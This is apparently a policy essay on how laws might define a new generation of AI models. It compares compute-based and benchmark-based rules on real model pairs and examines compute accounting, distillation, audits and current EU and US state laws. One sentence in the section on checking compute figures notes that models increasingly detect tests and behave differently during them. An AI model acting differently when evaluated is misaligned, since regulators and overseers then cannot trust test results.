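Economists can measure a step in units that matter outside AI, such as the time workers save. The experiment with translators that Mollick quotes in *Scaling* did this. Translators who used models trained with more compute worked faster, earned more and received higher grades. Their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute. The higher grades rule out the possibility that the translators were faster only because they were less careful.

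These results allow a rough estimate of what the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was worth to a translator. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by 12.3 percent and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. At those rates, the 1.8 tenfold increases between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would cut the time by about 21 percent, or a fifth of the working day, and raise earnings per minute by about 31 percent. The time horizon grew by a factor of 36 over the same step. These figures are compatible because a model may be able to handle much longer tasks on its own and still add only moderately to the output of someone who was already good at the job.

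Newer evidence also shows a wide gap between test scores and useful work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate those jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Such a standard is easy to understand, but it would show no step until a model passed, and then perhaps a very large one.

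*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect a rule based on ratios, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts. At that rate, a 25-fold gain in real work would take much longer than 17 months. Part of the difference may arise because employees give AI vague or even impossible tasks that a benchmark would exclude.

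Usefulness also depends on the users. Translators may get more from a model after a few months of practice, and a company may reorganize its work around the model, so the measured gain can grow while the model stays the same. Usefulness is therefore a good measure for economists studying the effects of a generation, but a poor one for a regulator who must classify a model before its release.

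## Combined definitions, tested on real models

Resource measures miss progress that comes from better methods, and capability scores exist only after a developer has trained the model. A definition could combine the two. Let R be the new model's training compute divided by that of a reference model, and let G be its gain over that model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Take a tenfold increase in compute and a 20-point gain as trial numbers. Four rules are then possible:

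- Both required: R ≥ 10 and G ≥ 20.
- Either sufficient: R ≥ 10 or G ≥ 20.
- Weighted score: ½ log₁₀ R + ½ (G / 20) ≥ 1.
- Screen: officials test any model with R ≥ 3, and it counts if G ≥ 20.

A model that exactly meets both trial numbers gets a weighted score of 1. The screen uses a lower multiple of compute because a tenfold screen would always give the same answer as the rule that requires both.

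A rule could use METR's time horizon instead of the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so a 20-point gain would mean a horizon about 16 times as long. The ECI is more convenient because it covers GPT-4.5, which is missing from the list of METR time horizons in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Reference model and new model | R | G | Both | Either | Weighted score | Screen |
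|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 67 | 21 | Yes | Yes | 1.44, yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | 10 | 11 | No | Yes | 0.79, no | Tested, no |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 0.3 | 12 | No | No | 0.06, no | Not tested |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 3.1 | 24 | No | Yes | 0.84, no | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 7 | No | No | 0.20, no | Not tested |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini | Probably below 1 | 1 | No | No | Near 0 or below, no | Not tested |
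| GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 16 | No | Yes | 0.98, no | Tested, no |

Most of the scores come from the September 2026 edition of the index, which Epoch AI publishes with 90 percent ranges. GPT-3 has no score, so its row uses InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Both scores in that row come from an older edition. The 21-point gain is very uncertain because InstructGPT's range runs from 80 to 112. Lee reported Astra's score of 166.

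The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for GPT-4.5, where the table uses the tenfold increase that Karpathy reported. Epoch AI derived its lower figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so a combined rule using that figure would count capability twice.

Only the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 passes all four rules. GPT-5 is not a full step beyond GPT-4.5 under any rule, but it is a step beyond GPT-4 under two of them. If officials always compare a new model with the last one that counted as a new generation, the rules divide OpenAI's five numbered models into different generations. If the rule requires both conditions or uses the weighted score, new generations start with GPT-4 and Astra. Under the screen, they start with GPT-4 and GPT-5. If either condition is enough, they start with GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Astra, but applying that rule to every release would start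 the third of these generations six months earlier, with GPT-5.4 Pro.

### GPT-4.5 and the disappointed testers

In early 2025, before GPT-4.5 came out, Epoch AI expected models with more than ten times GPT-4's compute to improve on GPT-4 at least as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Many testers thought GPT-4.5 fell short of that. Willison reports that Karpathy wrote that "everything is a little bit better" but not in ways that were easy to point to. When Karpathy asked the public to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, people preferred GPT-4o's in four rounds out of five.

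OpenAI's own comparisons were more favorable. People preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 57 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the kind of question, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 37 percent, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4o. On a programming benchmark it scored 45 percent, nearly twice GPT-4o's score but well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 to 65 percent. It also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. The first version of OpenAI's safety report on the model stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but OpenAI later removed that line. Interconnects disagreed with the line because GPT-4.5 was the largest model yet available to the public, but agreed that the extra scale had not clearly produced a jump in measured capabilities.

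The ECI results are more favorable. GPT-4.5 is 11 points above the original GPT-4 and 8 above the GPT-4o of November 2024, whereas GPT-4 was only about 7 points above GPT-3.5. By this measure the forecast was roughly right, although some of the gain must have come from two years of better methods. These scores also fit Karpathy's recollection of a hackathon two years earlier, where people struggled to find prompts that clearly showed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

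Much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 therefore came from comparing it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had been released two months earlier and scores 5 points higher on the index. That comparison is useful to a customer deciding what to buy, but a regulator who wants to know what ten times the compute achieved needs a comparison with an earlier non-reasoning model.

### How GPT-5 improved with less compute

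Epoch AI explained in September 2025 how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 after a smaller training run. Until about a year earlier, most developers had spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Researchers then found ways to use much more reinforcement learning productively, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling post-training adds $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling pre-training.

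Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In the example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would match a model that cost $202 million. The estimate is rough because it rests on limited data and the reduction varies by benchmark.

This shows that OpenAI could use a smaller model, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI's explanation is that the methods still needed a lot of experimentation, which takes more time and compute on a larger model. They also needed good training tasks, which take time to create. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure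 how much this mattered.

OpenAI hardly had enough chips for a much larger pre-training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that the company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Training GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's pre-training compute, as the old naming pattern implied, would have taken about 800,000 of the standard chips of the time, running for months.

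OpenAI's total research compute probably still rose. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, based on press reports of OpenAI's projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. About half of the 2025 compute went to research and development, so the amount used for that work would have more than doubled even if it had taken up all the 2024 capacity. Under a rule that counts only the final training run, OpenAI's resources would have appeared to fall during a year of rapid growth.

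People who tested GPT-5 did not agree that it was a new generation either. The forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called it an incremental step on the benchmarks and quoted a mathematician who noticed no improvement in mathematical work. METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was close to the existing trend. Wildeford had predicted 2 hours and 54 minutes. But these testers were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old and only 3 ECI points behind. Wildeford thought free users, who made up most of ChatGPT's users, would benefit most.

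### The return to larger runs

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, after which developers could no longer triple it cheaply. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good pre-training data or reinforcement-learning tasks prevented this.

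The forecast was correct. On December 2, 2026, Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's figures, reported an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model. That is 14 times the estimate for GPT-5 and about 4.5 times GPT-4.5's compute, if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4. According to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. That chip count is consistent with the estimate, since 100,000 chips would perform 8.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days if each can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that.

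The estimate could still be far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's database grades its figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. A tenfold error could put Astra below GPT-4.5, so OpenAI's statement is better evidence for the forecast than the estimate is. GPT-5's figure is also uncertain, ranging from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if Astra's figure were exact, R for this pair could be anywhere from about 5 to 47, so Astra may not meet the tenfold condition.

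OpenAI has not returned to its old pattern of increasing compute a hundredfold with each whole version number. Astra, two whole numbers after GPT-4, used about 45 times GPT-4's compute, while the old pattern would have required 10,000 times.

Other companies' 2026 flagships are harder to assign to a generation. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic has none among the seven, perhaps only because its newest models lack estimates. In June, its Claude Fable 5 got the highest ECI score of any model up to then. Outsiders therefore cannot apply the rules that need R to much of the current frontier.

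### What each rule gets wrong

A rule that requires both conditions misses gains from new methods. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, a larger gain than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it used only about three times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is a more extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet its time horizon is 42 minutes, nearly eight times GPT-4's. A developer could improve its models this way for years without starting a new generation. But the rule rarely counts a step that others would dispute, which makes it useful for a law that frees older models from oversight when a new generation arrives.

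Accepting either condition solves this problem but also counts models that used much more compute and improved little. GPT-4.5 qualifies on compute alone, and so does Grok 3, which used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 but gained only 8 points. Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that xAI used its compute less efficiently than its rivals, so a large training run partly made up for weaker methods. Such false positives could be acceptable in a safety-testing law, but a law that stopped covering older models once a new generation arrived might have ended supervision of GPT-4 because of GPT-4.5.

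Even the looser rule misses the reasoning models built on older base models. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further, which added about 18 percent to the compute, and R1 scored nearly 7 points higher. OpenAI's o1 scores 13 points higher than GPT-4o, and its time horizon is more than four times as long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1 as a single model because they share a pre-training run, but acknowledges that some post-trained versions could be significant in their own right.

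The weighted score needs an exchange rate between compute and capability, and nobody has justified one. Equal weights treat a tenfold increase in compute as equivalent to 20 ECI points. The observed gain per tenfold increase was about 7 points from Grok 2 to Grok 3, 12 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 14 from GPT-5 to Astra and 48 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. No single weight makes GPT-5 a step beyond GPT-4 and Astra a step beyond GPT-5, because the first requires a compute weight of at most 0.27 and the second requires at least 0.57.

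Adding the two together also has a perverse effect. If OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to reach the same abilities, GPT-5's score would have been half a point higher, although the model would have been no better. A regulator concerned about danger has no reason to count the less efficient version as the larger step, and should perhaps worry more about the efficient one, since other developers can copy it more easily.

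A screen is the most practical of the four. Officials can use planned compute to choose a few large models for testing, then base their decision on the results. But the evidence suggests that the screen may not select the right models. GPT-5 passes at 3.1 times GPT-4's compute, so a slightly lower estimate would have excluded it, and R1 would not be tested. A second screen for post-training compute could help. DeepSeek used about six times as much post-training compute for R1 as for V3, so a threefold screen would have caught R1 even though its total compute was almost the same as V3's.

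GPT-4o mini is a different kind of test case because it is a small model that matches an older, larger one, GPT-4. It has an ECI score of 127, against 126 for GPT-4, and cost $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4 at launch. Developers often distill such models from larger ones, although OpenAI has not published how it made this one. All four rules correctly put no step between the two models, but a law must also assign GPT-4o mini to a generation. In such cases, the law should use capability. If it used compute, GPT-4o mini might fall in an earlier generation than GPT-4, and its developer would then have lighter duties for a model with the same abilities.

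Many of these results would change if a step required 10 points instead of 20. A 10-point threshold arguably fits a tenfold increase in compute better, since the 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 brought 21 points. GPT-4.5 and Astra would then meet both conditions, and GPT-5 would be a step beyond GPT-4.5 under the rule that requires only one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", but whether it counted as a new generation under a law would depend on the threshold chosen.

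### The case for a continuous scale

Reasonable rules disagree this much perhaps because frontier capability does not rise in distinct steps. The ECI record supports this. It rose by 3.2 points or less in 15 of the 17 changes of leader between GPT-4's release and August 2026, and a straight line of 14 points a year has fitted the frontier well since September 2024.

The two exceptions were o1-mini and o1, which each raised the record by more than 6 points, taking it from 130 to almost 143 in the second half of 2024. This fits Wildeford's opinion that o1 most deserved the name GPT-5. If there has been a sharp step since GPT-4, it was this one, and it came from a new method.

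Wildeford also points out that developers can now improve a model through more pre-training, more reinforcement learning, more inference compute, or better tools and supporting software. They can make these improvements at different times, so there is less reason than in 2023 to expect large jumps at regular intervals. On this view, people should drop the word "generation" and report a model's score and the uncertainty around it.

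Permissions and prohibitions need discrete triggers, because a company either may start a training run or must wait. Laws often set thresholds on continuous quantities, such as speed or blood alcohol, though nobody believes that something special happens at the threshold. A legislature could do the same with the ECI and declare a new generation every 20 points, or about every 17 months at the current pace. But not every duty needs a discrete trigger. The amount of safety testing, for instance, could grow with the size of the gain, and then nobody would need to decide whether a generation had passed.

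If a cutoff is necessary, a scale with uncertainty ranges lets different rules treat doubtful cases differently. A cutoff 20 points above GPT-4 would be at 146.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model whose 90 percent range reached it, in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 was the first with a central estimate above it, in April, and GPT-5 was the first to be clearly above it, in August. A rule that requires safety tests could use the earliest of these dates, and a rule that exempts older models could use the latest.

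ECI scores shift between editions of the index, so a law that used them would have to fix the edition in advance. Otherwise, a company could find that an old product had crossed a threshold. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can have a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A model that was excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else might never reach the next threshold.

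## Which model and whose compute a regulator would count

Developers have a good deal of freedom over what they count as one model and what figure they give for its training compute. The rules tested above assume an agreed definition of a model and a single compute figure for each one.

A single pre-training run can produce dozens of versions that could each be called a model. The developer saves copies, known as checkpoints, during training. It can fine-tune the finished model in several ways, merge two versions by averaging their parameters, and sell the results under different names. It may keep the strongest version for its own staff. If a law counted every version as a new model, there would be new models every week. Counting only new pre-training runs would miss reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

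### When a changed model becomes a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model from the start of its large pre-training run. They treat anything the same company later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says such work is "never a new model". The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the EU's AI Act on them.

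A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's draft had a fixed threshold, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives as about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, this raised the threshold about a thousandfold, to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the new threshold.

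The line can be lower when the original model's developer keeps its training compute secret. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate that compute, and the model is in the EU's highest-risk class, the line is a third of the legal threshold for that class, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that is a sixth of the normal line.

These rules would classify two Chinese models oddly. Moonshot AI roughly doubled the training compute of Kimi K2 to make Kimi K2.5, which can process images. The EU would count K2 and K2.5 as one model because Moonshot did the work itself, but as two if another company had done the same work. DeepSeek-R1 added only about 18 percent to the compute of DeepSeek-V3, so the EU would not count it as a new model, whoever made it.

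The EU can accept this because it uses the one-third rule to decide who must document a modification, not to detect progress. Providers of the riskiest models must assess them throughout their lifecycle, so officials don't need to identify when an old model becomes a new one, as they would under a rule about generations.

California's SB 53 instead counts both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer toward a model's compute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York has since adopted the same wording, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that post-training could therefore push a model over the legal threshold even if pre-training did not.

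SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. This leaves the decision to the company that would have to do the extra work, just as Anthropic's policy lets Anthropic decide which models are "significantly more capable".

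Compute inherited from someone else's model probably doesn't make a company a frontier developer under California's law, which requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes a huge open-weight model therefore seems to be exempt, although Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether New York's version covers them.

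Models used only inside the company are harder to classify. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps the company's researchers might meet neither condition. In California, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but the transparency report is due only when outsiders get access. If a generation rule covered only released models, a developer could use a new generation internally for months before the rule applied to it.

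A generation rule could treat all models descended from one pre-training run as a family, add up the family's compute as California does, and judge the family by its strongest version, including any in internal use. The EU's one-third threshold for a new model should not decide when a generation begins. A one-third increase in compute is only an eighth of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a modification that creates a new model under EU law would usually fall far short of a new generation.

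### What goes into the total

When post-training took only about 1 percent of a model's compute, it hardly mattered how a regulator counted compute used outside pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025) report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and that many expected the share to grow.

As a general rule, the Commission asks providers of models that might belong to its highest-risk class to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, it counts only compute that contributed directly to parameter changes. The broader rule clearly covers the compute used to generate practice answers in reinforcement learning, but under the narrower one a developer could argue that answers the model never trained on don't count.

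Under the broad rule, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including any it discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without producing the rest. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

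Compute used in most failed experiments does not count. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method. This wording will become hard to apply as AI systems do more of the research, because a lesson might pass from one model to the next without any human learning it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related case in which a regulated model discovers a new design, and the developer uses that design to train a model that needs too little compute to be regulated.

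They also ask whether to count work twice when a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. Under the EU's general rule, the lost work should probably not count, because it contributed nothing to the final model. The chip records would still include it unless someone subtracted it.

For a merged model, the Commission adds the compute used to train its component models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, even though averaging them takes almost no compute. If both began as copies of the same base model, simple addition would count the base run twice, so the law should say that each run counts once.

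Developers also increasingly train with low-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits. A chip can typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts both equally, so C = 6ND gives the same total at either precision. But an 8-bit run may take only half as many chip-hours, and an inspector who converted those hours to operations at the 16-bit speed would report half the true total.

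### One model, six totals

The counting rule can change the total severalfold. The table uses an invented model with 100 billion active parameters, whose developer used a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters to write training text. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, compared with six for training. Each row adds one more activity to the count.

| Activity | Assumption | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
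|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 50 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 trillion tokens generated, 10 trillion of them used for training | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic text kept | 5 trillion tokens from the teacher | 0.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic text discarded | 45 trillion tokens from the teacher | 4.5 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Failed runs and experiments | A round figure | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
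| Training the teacher | 50 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

The largest total is 9.5 times the smallest, almost a tenfold step. California's wording mentions training and later modifications but not synthetic data, so a literal reading gives 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's broad rule gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could lower its EU total to the Californian one by publishing the synthetic text it used, though few companies would want to give that to their competitors.

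Suppose the reference model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it in pre-training. The new model has 5 times that compute if only pre-training counts, 7.7 times if reinforcement learning is included, and 16 times under the EU's broad rule. With a tenfold threshold, it would be a new generation only under the EU's rule.

A broad count suits a generation rule better, because under a narrow one a developer could avoid the rule by moving work from pre-training into reinforcement learning or synthetic data. But the reference model would have to be counted the same way, and its developer may have no record of the text it discarded years ago. A legislature could start the broad count with the first generation after the law takes effect and accept a rougher estimate for the first reference model.

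### Distilled models in New York

The teacher's training compute makes the largest difference in the example, and the EU does not count it. One teacher can help train many students, so if all of its training compute counted toward each student, almost any small model from a large company could look like a frontier model. But leaving it out can make a distilled model look much less advanced than it is.

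New York initially gave distilled models their own legal test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, an ordinary frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. A model distilled from a frontier model qualified if its own final training run cost more than $5 million. If a chip-hour costs $2.50 and each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations per second, $5 million buys two million chip-hours, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under these assumptions, distilled models needed about 35 times less compute to qualify.

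Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's definition of a frontier model, and Cooley confirms that it removes the distillation clause and the cost test. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

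The original clause covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. A developer that instead used the teacher to score the student's answers in reinforcement learning might have avoided it. The clause also required the student to be smaller than the teacher and to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", a phrase the act did not define. A company that distilled a competitor's model might not have known whether the teacher was a frontier model.

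Still, a generation test based on compute needs something like it. Suppose a large developer trains a teacher with 10^27 FLOP, keeps it for internal use and sells a student that took 5 × 10^24. Under the amended law, the developer must report on its assessments of risk from using the teacher internally, but the student is not a frontier model, so its release requires no transparency report. A tenfold rule would place the student more than two generations behind its teacher, even if customers could hardly tell them apart.

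A law could instead presume that a distilled model belongs to its teacher's generation unless tests show it is clearly weaker than the teacher. The regulator would then need to know which teacher the developer used, but not how much compute training the distilled model used.

### Who would check the figure

The easiest check is to ask the developer. EU providers must estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. They give the figure to two significant digits and describe how they estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, which is reasonable for a single threshold. But if both figures in a ratio can be that far off, a reported tenfold increase could be anywhere from 5.4-fold to 18.6-fold.

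California's SB 53 requires a transparency report that lists such things as a model's release date and intended uses, but not its training compute. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A false compute figure might not count as either, so a law that defines model generations should prohibit it explicitly.

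A regulator can use hardware records to test a declaration. At the speed assumed above, the invented model's pre-training would take about 21 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 87 days. If the records showed 40 million chip-hours, the developer would have to explain the difference, perhaps as reinforcement learning or lost work. The weak point of this test is that the regulator has to estimate what percentage of the chips' maximum speed the run achieved. A compute estimate that assumes 50 percent is two-thirds higher than one that assumes 30 percent, and usually only the developer can measure the actual percentage.

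Outside estimates, such as Epoch AI's, depend less on the developer's honesty than its own declarations do, but they are far less precise and don't exist for many of the newest models. An outsider would also be unlikely to discover how much synthetic text a company had discarded. A regulator can use such estimates to identify a suspiciously low declaration, but not to determine whether a model used eight or twelve times as much compute as another.

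An auditor with access to the company's records could do much better. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audits begin in January 2028 at the earliest, that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires such audits. Compliance audits do not necessarily cover compute, but a state that already requires auditors could ask them to check the count as well.

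*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for such a check, designed to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log all its computing work in a database, with the chip-hours used by each job. For research jobs, the log would also record the owner, chip type, time, code, data, and any further jobs each one started. For models answering questions, it would record whether the answers were later used in training.

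The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and sort the work by purpose. In one example, 64 percent of the compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent sits idle. Another 2 percent produces answers for customers that the company later uses in training. The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates, an estimate of the error, and a random sample of the projects it classed as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor would verify the breakdown.

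Dean and Larsen count a company's compute rather than one model's, so a generation test would have to adapt their method. An auditor could trace the records back from the finished model through every job that contributed to it, including the generation of synthetic text. The auditor would still have to convert chip-hours into operations, using each chip's speed and the share of that speed the job achieved. An experiment that helped three later models could not be assigned to any one of them, which is a practical reason to exclude experiments, as the EU does.

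A regulator could use capability tests instead, but models increasingly detect tests and may behave differently during them, which makes the results less reliable.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think these difficulties count against regulating individual models. States may answer the accounting questions differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state and not in another. Developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and officials would then have to investigate training practices at considerable cost without necessarily making anyone safer. They propose applying frontier rules to companies instead, for example those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute.

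*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that developers already update their models almost weekly. If models eventually learn continuously while in use, there may be no finished model for a regulator to classify. A rule that applies to companies would also cover internal models, small models and research practices without a separate definition for each.

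There is a strong argument for using a company's annual spending to decide who should have duties. Spending is easier to audit than the compute behind one model, because nobody has to divide shared experiments and synthetic data between models. Using it also removes much of the incentive to split a model into several products or move compute between training stages. California and New York already partly follow this approach, since they reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with large revenues.

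But company size alone is a poor guide to when those duties should apply. If a law requires new safety tests after a large advance, someone has to establish that the company's models have advanced, and annual spending shows that no better than training compute does. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that distilled a powerful model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that some requirements might focus on the properties of models, within a broader set of rules for the company.

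Regulators can therefore use a company's size to decide whom the law covers, and the compute and abilities of its model families to decide when a new test or review is due. Rules that release older models from oversight still have to identify models, because a company that sells both old and new ones does not belong to a single generation.

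## How present laws identify frontier models without defining a generation

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on the most capable general-purpose models. Each law identifies the models it covers mainly by a fixed threshold of training compute, and none uses generations to do so.

| Law or draft | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
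|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Companies can rebut the presumption | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Strictest duties only for developers with at least $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Heaviest duties only for developers with large revenues | Takes effect in January 2027 |
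| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted in July 2026, with audits from 2028 at the earliest |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | | Discussion draft in the US House |

The state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on all three. The bipartisan House draft would put the same line into federal law. It is apparently the draft behind the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the act was introduced in July from a discussion draft floated in June.

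The 10^26 FLOP threshold is older than any of these laws. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked after taking office. No model on the market had crossed the threshold when the order was issued, and Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, the number has no strong technical basis. Lawmakers probably kept it mainly because it was convenient to copy a definition that companies already knew.

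A fixed compute threshold can separate one generation from the next only once. After every leading model has exceeded it, it no longer distinguishes new models from old ones. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP separates GPT-3, which was far below it, from GPT-4, which was above it. But GPT-6 Astra is also above it, so the threshold doesn't distinguish Astra from GPT-4, although Astra used about 45 times as much compute.

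### The moving parts of the EU's rule

The EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in its highest-risk class for such models, "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, considering factors such as benchmark results, model size and number of users.

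A company above the threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. The Act treats this as an exception, and the Commission can reject the company's arguments. Still, because the comparison is with the most advanced models, the rule moves with the frontier even if nobody changes the threshold. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have been one of the largest in the world at the end of 2023, and its developer would have struggled to show that it was inferior. In December 2026, that is about a thirtieth of Astra's estimated training compute, so the developer has a much better case.

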